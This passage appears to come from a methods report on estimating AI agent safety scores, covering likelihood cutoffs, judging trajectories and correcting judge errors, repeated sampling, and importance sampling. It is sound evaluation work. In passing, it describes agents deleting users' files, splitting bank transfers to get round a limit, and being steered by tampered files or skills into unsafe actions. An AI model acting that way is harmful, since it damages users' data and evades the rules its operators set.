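An agent can express the same decision in many ways, and the cutoff applies to each of them separately. Suppose an agent refuses a dangerous request 60% of the time, always in the same words. The other 40% of the time, it reasons and then deletes the user's files. Its reasoning contains 20 places where it picks between two equally likely synonyms, which gives 2²⁰, or about a million, versions of the same deletion. Each version has a probability of about 0.0000004. If both responses have the same length, L_n is about 0.6² = 0.36, and with ε = 0.0001 the cutoff is 0.000036. Every version of the deletion falls below the cutoff, so the likely set contains only the refusal and S is 1, even though the agent deletes the files in 40% of runs.

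The score can also be too low. If the deletion always used the same words and the refusals varied, S would be 0 for an agent that refuses most of the time. Scores that are too high are probably more common with harmful requests, because refusals tend to be short and formulaic, whereas an agent that goes ahead has to plan, call tools and react to results. The covered probability M reveals the problem in both cases. It is 0.6 in the example, so the score leaves out 40% of runs.

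Research on memorized text shows that slightly different wordings can together hold much more probability than the exact wording alone. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) gave models 50 tokens from a book and calculated the chance that they would continue with the next 50. They used a fixed cutoff of 0.001, which is reasonable when every output has the same length. For Llama 2 70B and *The Great Gatsby*, 1,606 passages fell short of the cutoff when only the exact wording counted, but reached it when the researchers included versions that differed by up to five token edits. The combined probability of these versions averaged 0.086 and went as high as 0.863. In one case with a combined probability of 0.777, the typical change was a space next to a dash. Counting only the exact wording should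 work better for memorized text, where the model has learned one particular version, than for an agent explaining its next step, which usually has no such version to reproduce.

The same problem came up in formal verification long before language models. Andrés, D'Argenio and van Rossum (2008), in *Significant Diagnostic Counterexamples in Probabilistic Model Checking*, describe a small system that can go left or right and then loop any number of times before it reaches a failure. The six most likely individual paths all go left, but the right-hand side has a total probability of 0.6, spread over paths with probabilities of 0.006 or less. Fixing only the most likely paths would leave most of the risk in place. Andrés and colleagues therefore group paths that differ only in their loops, which gives a right-hand group with a probability of 0.6 and a left-hand group with a probability of 0.4.

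For agents, surprises from the environment may have a similar effect. In a one-step test by Yang and colleagues, models had a higher branching factor after feedback that invalidated part of their plan than after feedback they expected. An agent that has hit an error may therefore spread its probability over more continuations, so each one is less likely to reach the cutoff. Suppose half of all runs go smoothly, with 1.2 effective options per token, and the other half hit an error and have 1.5. If the trajectories within each half are equally likely, after 50 tokens each error trajectory is about 70,000 times less likely than each smooth one. With ε = 0.0001, all the error trajectories drop out of the likely set. An evaluator who wants to know whether an agent cuts corners after an error would then see only runs without errors.

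### Grouping trajectories by what the agent does

One remedy is to add up the probabilities of all trajectories that amount to the same behavior and apply the cutoff to the total. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) similarly adds up the likelihoods of answers to a question that mean the same thing, to measure how uncertain a model is about the meaning instead of the wording. In the example with the synonyms, grouping would leave one refusal with a probability of 0.6 and one deletion with 0.4. Both would pass any sensible cutoff, and S would be 0.6.

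Agents seem to have far fewer ways to act than ways to word what they write. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) had four models each answer 200 questions ten times, using tools to search for documents, retrieve them and submit an answer. On average, ten runs on the same question produced 2.3 different action sequences for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2 for Llama 3.1 70B. Ten runs are too few to reveal rare actions, and these agents had only three tools. An agent with access to a command line would probably have many more action sequences, but listing them would still be much more manageable than listing texts.

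Deciding what counts as the same action is harder. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) separates the names of the tools an agent calls from their arguments, and predicts much more variation in the arguments. Grouping by tool name would be simple, but it would treat deleting a temporary file and deleting a customer database as the same action. *GraphACM* (2026) records actions and the observations around them, leaves out the agent's reasoning, and merges equivalent states. This would solve the synonym problem, but text can itself be harmful, for example if an agent reveals a password in its final message. For a safety score, a group has to be narrow enough that the judge would give every trajectory in it the same label, but wide enough to include trivial variations.

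Calculating a group's probability is also harder than calculating that of a single trajectory. Cooper and colleagues point out that, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token text has more than a trillion variants that differ from it in at most two tokens. They add up the probabilities of the likely variants that a search finds, which gives a lower bound. The alternative is to run the agent repeatedly and count how often each group occurs, which doesn't require access to the model's probabilities. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) describes weighting groups of answers by sequence probability and by frequency.

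Grouping trajectories matters only because there is a cutoff. Without one, the total unsafe probability would be the same whether an evaluator added it up by wording or by action.

### Cutoff, no cutoff or a coverage target

That is a good argument for having no cutoff. S then equals the overall probability that a run is safe, M is 1, and nobody has to choose ε or decide which wordings to group together. Sampling doesn't require a cutoff, and it can still work when the behavior is rare. Angell and colleagues can estimate harmful-output probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples by drawing the samples from a less safe version of the model and correcting for the difference. Their estimates still have a margin of error, and they built the method for single answers, not for agents.

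A cutoff has a different advantage. It defines a finite set that a search could, in principle, examine completely, and if the search finds no unsafe trajectory, that is a definite result about the set. Making ε smaller strengthens the result but quickly becomes expensive. These are the figures for the first invented agent at 50 tokens:

| ε | Covered probability | Trajectories to examine |
|---|---|---|
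| 1 | 3.4% | 501 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 25% | 20 million |
| 10⁻⁸ | 62% | 214 billion |
| 10⁻¹⁸ | 99% | about 10²⁰ |

Replacing L_n with the geometric mean would help with part of the problem. At ε = 10⁻⁴, this agent's covered probability would rise from 25% to 88% at 50 tokens, and from 0.015% to 73% at 200 tokens. The baseline would also be easier to estimate, because no single trajectory dominates an average of logarithms. But the 50-token set would contain about 10¹⁵ trajectories, far too many to examine one by one.

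The third option is to set a target for M, such as 95%, and add trajectories, starting with the most likely, until the set reaches it. The bound on the overall chance of a safe run then leaves at most five percentage points of uncertainty from the remaining behavior. Nuclear engineers face a similar choice when they calculate accident risk from hundreds of thousands of combinations of component failures. *Various Ways to Quantify BDMPs* (2020) reports that the program RiskSpectrum PSA uses a cutoff to make such calculations practical while keeping the effect of the discarded combinations within acceptable bounds. For agents, a coverage target makes more sense than a fixed ε because it directly limits the uncertainty in the score, which is what matters to the reader. The target is realistic only for short outputs or for trajectories grouped by action, since the invented agent would need more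 than 10¹⁷ separate wordings to reach 95%.

For most agents, it is best to estimate the unsafe probability without a cutoff and to use a search with a small ε to find specific unsafe trajectories. Anyone who publishes a score with a cutoff should report ε and M next to S. Lin and colleagues report neither for their experiments, and their search program applies the cutoff through its own pruning rules, so readers can't tell how much of each agent's behavior the scores describe.

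Estimating M takes little extra work once the cutoff is known. The evaluator runs the agent normally, multiplies together the token probabilities in each run, and counts the runs whose product reaches the cutoff. If 50 out of 200 do, M is about 0.25, give or take six percentage points.

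## Judging whether a trajectory is safe

The judge needs a rule about what counts as unsafe to label every trajectory in the score as safe or unsafe, and evaluators use very different rules. Judges make mistakes even with a clear rule, and when the true score is near the top of the scale, a small error rate can hide it.

### Final states, executed actions and attempts

Suppose the file-tidying agent permanently deletes a folder, notices its mistake and restores the files from a backup. A judge that checks only the final state will find nothing wrong, but one that checks the agent's actions will find a deletion nobody asked for. If the file system had blocked the deletion, only a judge that counts attempts would call the run unsafe.

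*OpenAgentSafety* (2025) uses a script to check the final state for specific damage, such as deleted files or published confidential data. This check misses failed attempts to do damage, so a judge model also reads the agent's thoughts and actions. *BeSafe-Bench* (2026) counts only executed actions that visibly change the environment.

In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) count a run as unsafe if the agent executes an action that breaks a safety rule, even if it never reaches the harmful goal. They gave agents harmful requests with and without "skills", which are reusable instructions for ordinary tasks. Of 151 runs that were safe without skills, 50 became unsafe with them. In 24 of those 50, the agent didn't complete the harmful task, so a judge looking for completed goals would have called them safe.

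That study doesn't count blocked actions, so its rate of unsafe runs can fall when the researchers add a guard, a program that checks each tool call before it runs. On *LPS-Bench* (2026), a set of long computer tasks, the guard cut the share of unsafe runs from 66.2% to 20.0%. The model and its skills stayed the same, so the agent itself was no more careful. A score based on executed actions therefore describes the agent together with its guard. A score based on attempts is more useful if the agent might later run with a weaker guard or none.

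### Malformed tool calls

Lin and colleagues treat trajectories with malformed tool calls as safe, reasoning that a broken call never takes effect and so can't do any harm. The environment first checks whether each tool call is valid and can run. If a call fails this check, the trajectory is labeled "safe" without going to the judge.

One objection to counting failed attempts as safe is that it raises the scores of clumsy agents. Suppose two agents try to delete a user's files in 40% of runs. One always writes the command correctly and scores 0.6, while the other gets it wrong half the time and scores 0.8. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the rule could inflate the scores of weaker models. They reply that Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model they tested, benefits most from the rule and still scores lowest. On tasks where the four models' greedy verdicts differed, it averaged 0.18, compared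 with 0.55 for Qwen2.5-32B.

This is a good defense of that one comparison because the bias works against the result. It doesn't make the scores accurate, and it wouldn't support a result in which a clumsy model scored highest. Fixing the clumsy agent's formatting would lower its score from 0.8 to 0.6, even though its choices would be the same.

Retries are another problem, because it is unclear what label a trajectory gets if the first call fails and the second causes harm. An agent can correct a call and try again after an error message, and Lin and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-8B often did. It would be better to treat a broken call as one step, let the run continue and label the whole trajectory. Evaluators who care about attempts can separately count the broken calls that would have been harmful if they had worked.

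An agent's safety score can vary greatly depending on whether it counts attempted or completed violations. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) asked two models to transfer money in a simulated bank. The rules set a limit of $1,000 per transfer and banned splitting larger sums. One version blocked forbidden transfers, and the other recorded them but let them through. On requests that involved some arithmetic, Llama 3.1 attempted a violation in 82% of cases in the blocking version and completed one in 41% of cases in the permissive version. If these were shares of runs on a single task, the agent would score 0.18 when counting attempts and 0.59 when counting completed violations.

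Yu and colleagues conclude that the environment's enforcement stopped nearly half of the unsafe intentions. But the 41% comes from the version that blocked nothing, so blocking can't explain the gap. The agent may have behaved differently in the two versions. In their example, a request to move $2,000 led to one $2,000 transfer in the blocking version and two $1,000 transfers in the permissive one. To find out how many attempts fail, an evaluator has to count attempts and effects in the same runs.

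### Timing, severity and unclear cases

In BARC-Bench, the set of office tasks by Li and colleagues, one harmful action makes the whole run unsafe, even if the agent then finishes the job or asks the user for guidance. This rule makes sense for irreversible actions, and it saves computing time because the evaluator can stop a run at the first violation. However, it treats an agent that restores a deleted folder the same as one that leaves it deleted. *HINTBench* (2026) labels the whole trajectory and also marks each risky step, which makes it easier to apply a different rule later.

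The safety score needs a yes-or-no label. If the judge gave grades between 0 and 1, the same formula would produce an average grade rather than a probability. *AgentCanary* (2026) argues that binary evaluation is too coarse and gives separate scores for outcomes, security awareness and usefulness. Yes-or-no labels seem easier to agree on, though. In *AgentBoundary* (2026), annotators agreed 98.6% of the time on a yes-or-no label for tool misuse and 91.5% of the time on a risk grade from 0 to 3. An evaluator can use the yes-or-no label for the score and record severity separately.

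Some cases remain unclear even after careful reading. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), three people judged whether each of 84 agent actions was safe, and all three agreed on 70. The team dropped eight samples from the wider labelling exercise, four of them because the scenario was ambiguous. Lin and colleagues also removed tasks whose outputs their judge could not label reliably.

Dropping unclear cases can make a score look more certain than it is. Suppose 95% of an agent's behavior is clearly safe, 1% is clearly unsafe and 4% is unclear. Dropping the unclear 4% gives a score of 0.95 ÷ 0.96 = 0.990, but if all of it were unsafe, the score would be 0.95. *AgentAuditor* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) provides "strict" and "lenient" labels for ambiguous cases, so an evaluator can report the score both ways.

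### How judge errors move the score

A judge can miss unsafe runs and flag safe ones. Let u be the true unsafe share, d the detection rate (the share of unsafe runs that the judge flags) and f the false-alarm rate (the share of safe runs that it flags). The flagged share F is then

F = u × d + (1 − u) × f

Suppose 1% of an agent's behavior is unsafe, and the judge catches 90% of it but also flags 2% of safe runs. The flagged share is 0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0288, so the score reads 0.971 instead of 0.99. More than two thirds of the flagged runs are false alarms. The same judge would distort other scores as follows:

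| True score | Score from the judge's labels | Flagged share ÷ true unsafe share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.980 | – |
| 0.999 | 0.979 | 21 |
| 0.99 | 0.971 | 2.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.892 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.540 | 0.92 |
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.90 |

The largest absolute error is at the bottom of the scale, where an agent that is never safe scores 0.10, but nobody would deploy that agent either way. Near 1, the errors can hide differences that matter. An agent with a true score of 0.999 is ten times less likely to act unsafely than one with 0.99, yet their measured scores are less than 0.01 apart. Nearly all runs are safe there, so even a low false-alarm rate produces more flags than real violations do. Missed violations affect the score much less. With no false alarms, the same judge would give the agent with a true score of 0.99 a measured score of 0.991.

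Running the agent more times reduces sampling error but not judge error. As the number of runs grows, the flagged share settles at 2.88% instead of the true share of unsafe runs.

### Correcting the score

If d and f are known, the equation for F can be solved for u. Subtracting f from both sides gives F − f = u × (d − f), so

u = (F − f) ÷ (d − f)

In the example, u = (0.0288 − 0.02) ÷ (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.01, which gives the correct score of 0.99. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to judge models. For a score with a likelihood cutoff, F is the flagged share of the probability in the likely set, and d and f must be weighted the same way.

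The correction becomes unreliable when d is close to f. If a judge flags 30% of unsafe runs and 25% of safe ones, an error of one percentage point in F moves the estimate of u by 20 points. If the two rates are equal, the labels contain no information about safety and the formula divides by zero. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends checking and reporting the difference d − f before trusting any corrected result.

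Near a score of 1, the correction also needs a very precise value of f. An evaluator who estimated f at 3% instead of 2% would get an unsafe share of −0.14%. The usual fix is to replace a negative result with zero, which would make this agent look perfect. The variance formula that Lee and colleagues use gives the number of hand-labelled trajectories needed to estimate f precisely enough. With 200 labelled safe trajectories, the standard error of u is about 1.1 percentage points, more than the 1% being measured, however many times the agent runs. Reducing the margin of error to half a percentage point would take about 4,000 labelled safe trajectories.

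A judge's error rates can also change from one agent to the next. If f were 2% for the agent used to calibrate the judge but 3% for the agent under test, the corrected unsafe share would be 2.1% instead of 1%. Fiedler found large differences of this kind when judge models graded answers to biology questions. For one judge, d − f was 0.09 on the answers of Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 on those of Qwen 2.5 7B. In one comparison, using the same calibration for both models gave the wrong accuracy ranking with high confidence. The same could happen when judges grade trajectories, because agents also differ in how they explain themselves and use tools.

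The correction is even less reliable for a single task. Runs on the same task often look alike, so a judge that misreads one will probably misread most of the others. Its false-alarm rate might average 2% across a benchmark but be close to 100% on a task where the right action looks suspicious.

### How accurate judges are

Several teams have compared model and human judgments of agent trajectories. *Agent-SafetyBench* (2024) fine-tuned a small model to make these judgments, and Lin and colleagues use that benchmark's default judge. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Li and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol on BARC-Bench, and *DailySafe* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5.

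| Judge | Trajectories | Judge agrees with people | People agree with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B | 200 | 91.5% | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 160 | 78.1% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 300 | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 89.7% | – |

The rows can't be used to rank the judges, because the tasks and labelling rules differ. The 78.1% is for GPT-5.4 against individual annotators, and it rises to 85.2% on the 128 trajectories where both annotators agreed. The reviewers for BARC-Bench saw the judge's verdicts before giving their own, which may have raised the agreement. The 91.5% for the judge that Lin and colleagues use was measured on runs of Gemini-1.5-Flash, but their own agents are Llama and Qwen models.

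Agreement of around 90% is too low for measuring scores near 1. If a judge were wrong on 10% of safe runs and 10% of unsafe ones, an agent with a true score of 0.99 would get 0.892. Agreement also doesn't give d and f separately. When 1% of runs are unsafe, a judge that calls everything safe is right 99% of the time. Combined measures, such as F1, which combines detection and precision, have the same weakness. Wang (2026) found in *Safety, or Just Capability?* that always answering "unsafe" earns an F1 of 0.690 on R-Judge, a benchmark of stored agent runs, which is higher than five of the 21 models tested.

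*ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) contains 503 safe and 497 unsafe trajectories, and human reviewers checked all the labels. GPT-5.4 caught 87.1% of the unsafe trajectories, but only 68.5% of the trajectories it flagged were unsafe. That implies about 199 false alarms, or 40% of the safe trajectories. With those error rates, an agent with a true score of 0.99 would get a measured score of about 0.60. The false-alarm rate on ordinary runs is probably lower, because the benchmark pairs safe and unsafe versions of the same risky scenario. However, a judge that does well on one benchmark can do much worse on another. GPT-5.2 was right on 90.8% of trajectories in R-Judge but only 69.0% in ATBench.

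Judges also miss violations that a simple program can find. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared rules that match forbidden tool calls with a judge model, Gemini 3 Flash. The model read the code for the rules and the whole conversation, including every tool call, but missed 12 of the 27 violations that the rules caught. Giving it the full server logs didn't help, and it raised two false alarms. The sample is small, but evaluators can easily act on the result by using code for anything a fixed rule can decide and leaving the rest to the model.

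### Auditing a judge

An audit compares the judge's labels with human labels. The annotators need a written rule that covers attempts, repaired damage and unclear cases. They should work without seeing the judge's verdicts, as the annotators in *AURA-Eval* did. For ATBench, two reviewers checked each trajectory independently and a third settled disagreements.

The trajectories should come from the agent under test. A simple random sample is inefficient, since 300 runs of an agent that is unsafe 1% of the time contain only about three unsafe runs. Sorting the runs by the judge's label first works better. Suppose the agent runs 10,000 times and the judge flags 288 runs. People label all 288 and find that 90 are unsafe. They then label 500 of the other 9,712, chosen at random, and find no unsafe ones. With 95% confidence, fewer than 0.6% of the unflagged runs are unsafe. The unsafe share of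 the 10,000 runs is therefore between 0.9% and about 1.5%, and the score is between 0.985 and 0.991.

This audit takes 788 hand labels and doesn't require d or f, so it avoids the unstable division in the correction formula. It assumes that the human labels are right. The result applies only to this agent, so comparing two agents takes two audits.

If the evaluator changes the judge's instructions because of the audit, the new version needs testing on fresh trajectories. Li and colleagues used their reviewers' objections to improve the BARC-Bench judge, so the 90.0% agreement may not hold for the improved version.

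## Estimating the score by running the agent many times

The simplest way to estimate the safety score is Monte Carlo estimation: run the agent many times in the same configuration, have the judge label every run, and report the share labelled safe. The calculation doesn't need to weight the runs by probability because the sampler already produces more probable trajectories more often. A trajectory with a probability of 0.55 turns up in about 55 runs out of 100, and one with a probability of 0.12 in about 12.

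Without a cutoff, the share of safe runs is therefore an unbiased estimate of the overall chance of a safe run. With a likelihood cutoff, the evaluator discards runs whose probability falls below it and takes the share of safe runs among the rest. In 100 typical runs of the file-tidying agent, 97 reach the cutoff and 85 of those are safe, so S is 85 ÷ 97 = 0.876.

### The mistake of weighting runs twice

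Since the definition of S multiplies each label by a probability, an evaluator might do the same with the sampled runs. That counts the probabilities twice:

| What the agent does | Runs out of 100 | Runs × probability |
|---|---|---|
| Archives the old files | 55 | 30.25 |
| Asks the user | 25 | 6.25 |
| Deletes the old files (unsafe) | 12 | 1.44 |
| Compresses the largest files | 5 | 0.25 |

The safe rows in the last column add up to 36.75 out of 38.19, which gives a score of 0.962 instead of 0.876. The error always exaggerates whatever the agent does most often, so it can also make an agent look less safe. If the agent deleted the files with probability 0.55 and archived them with probability 0.12, the error would lower its score from 0.433 to 0.208.

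With long trajectories, the mistake discards nearly all the data. For the hypothetical agent that writes 50 tokens and makes its main choice 90% of the time at each one, about five of 1,000 runs would consist entirely of main choices, and those five would carry around 94% of the weight.

Weighting trajectories explicitly by probability is right when a list contains each distinct trajectory once, however often the agent would produce it. A search through the tree of trajectories gives such a list, so the unweighted fraction that Lin and colleagues seem to describe would be correct for random runs but wrong for the output of their search program. Removing duplicates from a random sample gives such a list only if the sample contains nearly everything the agent does. That works when there are only four trajectories, but a real agent hardly ever repeats itself word for word. There are then almost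 no duplicates to remove, and weighting the runs by probability is the same mistake as before.

Weights are also necessary when the runs come from a different distribution than the agent's own, as they do in importance sampling.

### How much a number of runs can prove

If the true unsafe probability is u, the unsafe share among n independent runs has a standard error of

√(u × (1 − u) ÷ n)

For u = 0.12 and 100 runs, the standard error is 3.2 percentage points, and halving it takes four times as many runs. In practice u is unknown, so people usually substitute the observed share of unsafe runs. This fails when none of the observed runs is unsafe, because the formula then gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the agent is certain to be safe.

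The Clopper–Pearson interval avoids the problem by using the probability of the observed count directly. Suppose 12 runs out of 100 are unsafe. The upper limit is the value of u at which 12 or fewer unsafe runs would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the lower limit is the value at which 12 or more would. The 95% interval runs from 6.4% to 20.0%, which corresponds to a chance of a safe run between 0.80 and 0.94. With 120 unsafe runs out of 1,000, the interval for u narrows to roughly 10% to 14%.

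When unsafe behavior is rare, even a large sample leaves an interval that is wide relative to the estimate. Ten unsafe answers in 10,000 give an interval from 0.048% to 0.18%, so the upper end is nearly four times the lower end. Angell and colleagues warn that their estimates from 10,000 samples are less reliable for the questions with the lowest probabilities of harm.

When no run is unsafe, only the upper limit matters. If each run has probability u of being unsafe, the chance of n safe runs in a row is (1 − u)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit of u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This is close to 3 ÷ n, an approximation called the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. An agent with no unsafe run in 100 could still be unsafe about 3% of the time, at 95% confidence. (The two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval puts only 2.5% in each tail, so its upper limit is 3.6%.)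 The approximation is poor for very small samples, but the exact formula still works. It shows that five safe runs, which counted as a perfect record on a BARC-Bench task, are compatible with an unsafe probability of up to 45%.

Showing that an agent is unsafe on fewer than 0.1% of runs takes about 3,000 runs without an unsafe one. If one of those runs is unsafe, we can only conclude that the rate is below 0.16%. Even an agent that meets the 0.1% limit can easily fail this test. If its true rate is 0.05%, it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 runs without an unsafe one.

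Evaluators should fix the number of runs in advance, because someone who keeps adding runs until the limit looks good enough will approve more bad agents than the stated 5%. The runs also have to be independent, so the evaluator must restore the files, mailbox or database before each one. Otherwise an agent might start with a folder that an earlier run already tidied, which would make it a different task.

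### Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) tests single answers by sampling repeatedly from the same prompt. The method's name comes from reliability engineering, where manufacturers heat, shake or overload components to make weak ones fail sooner. Here the main stress is a higher decoding temperature, and the result for each prompt is the share of answers that fail.

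Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B) answered about 90 prompts from AIR-BENCH 2024, a safety benchmark, with five from each of 18 risk categories. In the shallow test, they answered each prompt three times at temperature 0. In the deep test, they answered each prompt 100 times at temperature 0, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8. A judge model labelled the answers, and any answer that wasn't both safe and coherent counted as a failure.

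GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma 3N E4B looked almost equally safe in the shallow test, with scores of 0.989 and 0.978. In the deep test at temperature 0, GPT-OSS-20B failed on 7.8% of answers and Gemma 3N E4B failed on 19.5%. Broadwater concludes that shallow testing hid a large difference in reliability.

The number of runs can't explain that gap. Both tests used the same prompts at temperature 0, and the average of three answers has the same expected value as the average of 100. The shallow test gave 1 point for a safe answer, half a point for one that failed to refuse clearly, and nothing for the rest. In the deep test, 80.5% of Gemma's answers were safe and 14.1% failed to refuse clearly, so its shallow score should be about 0.876. With 270 answers, the standard error is at most 0.017, so the actual score of 0.978 is six standard errors too high. Something else must have differed between the two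 tests, possibly the way the answers were judged. The failure rates are still informative because they rest on 9,000 answers per model, but they don't show that averaging three answers per prompt is misleading.

The comparison between the models also depends on what counts as a failure. Most of GPT-OSS-20B's failures were gibberish, which made up 6.1% of its answers. If only harmful answers count, Gemma failed 4.2 times as often as GPT-OSS-20B. Adding answers without a clear refusal raises the ratio to 11.4, and adding gibberish lowers it to 2.5.

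Raising the sampling temperature was a weak stress test. The failure rate barely changed with temperature for three of the models, and for GPT-OSS-20B it fell from about 8% at temperature 0 to about 3% at 0.8.

Broadwater also finds that estimates settle after 20 to 50 samples per prompt, and suggests stopping once they do. That is reasonable for failure rates of 10% or 20%, but it would be a bad rule for rare failures, because the estimate stays at zero until the first failure appears and so looks settled from the start. An agent that acts unsafely in 1% of runs has about a 61% chance of showing no failures in 50 runs.

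The procedure is cheap for short answers. Broadwater calculates that 50 answers to each of 225 prompts would cost $0.95 per model, including the judge. At that price, the 3,000 runs needed to bound an unsafe probability at 0.1% would cost about 25 cents for one prompt. If each agent run used 100 times as many tokens, the cost would be around $25 per task. That is affordable for a few important tasks but not for a whole benchmark.

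### One run on each of many tasks

Single-run testing can be sound, though critics sometimes treat it as unsound in general. If an evaluator draws one random run for each of 500 tasks, the share of unsafe runs is an unbiased estimate of the average unsafe probability across those tasks. The runs have to use the agent's real decoding rule, since a single greedy run per task isn't guaranteed to give an unbiased estimate.

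One run per task is the best use of a fixed number of runs when the aim is to estimate the average score over a large pool of similar tasks. Suppose the agent always fails on 10% of the tasks in the pool and never fails on the others. With 1,000 runs, testing 1,000 tasks once each gives a standard error of 0.95 percentage points. Testing 100 tasks ten times each gives 3 points, because repeating a task always gives the same result. If the agent instead had a 10% chance of failing on every task, both plans would give 0.95 points. Spreading the runs over more tasks therefore never increases the standard error, and can reduce it.

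But one run per task can't distinguish those two agents, which a company choosing tasks to automate would treat very differently. The first could safely do 90% of the work once somebody had found the tasks to avoid, while the second has no safe tasks. Two runs per task would separate them, because the first would be unsafe on both runs for 10% of tasks and the second for only 1%.

Finding out which tasks lead to unsafe behavior takes far more runs than estimating a benchmark total. *SkillSafetyBench* ran GPT-5.4 in the Codex coding agent three times on the same 60 cases, in which tampered files are meant to steer the agent into doing something unsafe. The agent acted unsafely in 25, 25 and 29 cases, an average of 43.9% with a standard deviation of 3.8 points, so one run would have been good enough to estimate the total.

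The totals for individual risk domains, with ten cases each, varied much more between runs. In the domain for corrupted or leaked output, the agent was unsafe in two cases on the first run and six on each of the two later runs. This domain looked like the safest of the six after the first run but was the second most dangerous in both later ones.

The results for the 30 narrower categories look steadier than they are. Each category has only two cases, so its count can only be 0, 1 or 2, and "varied by at most one" rules out very little. Still, 16 categories had the same count on all three runs, compared with the five or so expected if every case had the same 44% chance of going wrong. Many of the cases therefore probably have an unsafe probability close to 0 or 1, but three runs aren't enough to identify which.

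### Sampling from a less safe model

Plain sampling becomes inefficient when unsafe behavior is rare. If an agent is unsafe on 0.1% of its runs, an evaluator who runs it 100 times has a 90% chance of seeing no unsafe runs. The standard error of the estimated probability is 0.32 percentage points, about three times the true value.

Importance sampling uses a substitute model instead, a version of the original that the evaluator has altered to make the unsafe behavior more frequent. Suppose the substitute is unsafe on 20% of its runs, and every unsafe trajectory is 200 times as likely as it was under the original. Each unsafe run then gets a weight of 1 ÷ 200 = 0.005. In 100 draws, about 20 will be unsafe, and the estimate is 20 × 0.005 ÷ 100 = 0.001, or 0.1%. If 24 happen to be unsafe, the estimate is 0.12%. The standard error is

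0.005 × √(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 100) = 0.0002

or 0.02 points, about 16 times smaller than with plain sampling. To match it, the evaluator would need around 25,000 plain runs.

In general, let P(r) be the probability of a trajectory under the original model and Q(r) its probability under the substitute. For n draws from the substitute,

estimated unsafe probability = (sum of J(r) × P(r) ÷ Q(r) over the draws) ÷ n

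Safe runs add nothing because J is 0 for them. The estimate is unbiased because the substitute produces each trajectory with probability Q(r), which cancels the Q(r) in the weight. This works only if the substitute can produce every unsafe trajectory that the original can.

The same formula applies to agents. If the environment responds to a given call in the same way for both models, the probabilities of its replies appear in both P and Q and cancel, so they don't affect the weight. But P must include the original model's decoding rule. If top-p would have removed any token in a trajectory, P is zero and the trajectory gets zero weight.

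Angell and colleagues tested the method on harmful questions they had also asked 10,000 times each. On most questions, 1,000 draws from the substitute gave nearly the same estimate as 10,000 plain samples. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling. For example, 500 draws can be enough to estimate a probability around 0.0001, but 500 plain samples would contain an event that rare only about 5% of the time. The method also worked for harmless but leading questions that could prompt a model to flatter the user or make things up. It reduced the number of samples most for flattery, which was the rarer of the two.

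This check can't reliably test very small estimates, because ten thousand samples can't produce a value between zero and 0.0001 and the comparison leaves out questions on which plain sampling found nothing. Some of the published estimates are far below 0.0001. For a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimate is 5 × 10⁻¹² for Phi-4 and exactly zero for Qwen2.5-7B. The true probability can't be zero when a model samples from its full vocabulary, so the zero only means the draws missed whatever harmful answers exist.

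Building the substitute requires access to the model's weights, so outside evaluators can't use this version of the method on most commercial models. The experiments also left out models that reason before answering.

### How weights go wrong

In the example with the weight of 0.005, the substitute makes every unsafe trajectory more likely by the same factor. Suppose instead that the agent can go wrong in two ways, deleting files and emailing them to a stranger, each with a probability of 0.05%. The substitute deletes files on 20% of its runs but emails them on only 0.005%. A deletion then has a weight of 0.0025, and an email has a weight of 10.

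In 100 draws, there is a 99.5% chance that no email occurs. The estimate is then about 0.05%, half the true value, with an apparent standard error of 0.01 points. One time in 200, an email occurs and the estimate jumps to more than 10%. The average over many repetitions is correct, but almost every estimate is wrong, and the evaluator cannot tell from the data. The actual standard error is 0.71 points, larger than with plain sampling.

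Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the error into two parts. If q is the unsafe probability of the substitute and u that of the original, then

(standard error ÷ u)² = (1 − q + D) ÷ (n × q)

D measures how unevenly the weights are spread over the unsafe trajectories, and is 0 if the weights are all equal. A good substitute has to act unsafely often and, when it does, go wrong in the same ways and proportions as the original.

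Long trajectories make the second requirement very hard to meet. A trajectory's weight is a product of one ratio for each token the model writes:

P(r) ÷ Q(r) = [P(t₁) ÷ Q(t₁)] × [P(t₂ | t₁) ÷ Q(t₂ | t₁)] × …

Even tiny differences add up. Suppose the original often chooses between two synonyms with equal probability, and the substitute picks one of them 55% of the time. These choices have nothing to do with safety, but each one multiplies 1 + D by about 1.01. With the original at 0.1%, the substitute at 20% and 100 draws, the standard error grows as follows:

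| Synonym choices in each trajectory | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 |
| 50 | 0.03 |
| 500 | 0.28 |
| 1,000 | 3.4 |

Plain sampling has a standard error of 0.32 points regardless of run length. The method therefore loses most of its advantage over plain sampling after 500 choices, and after 1,000 it is ten times worse. Agents routinely write thousands of tokens in a single run.

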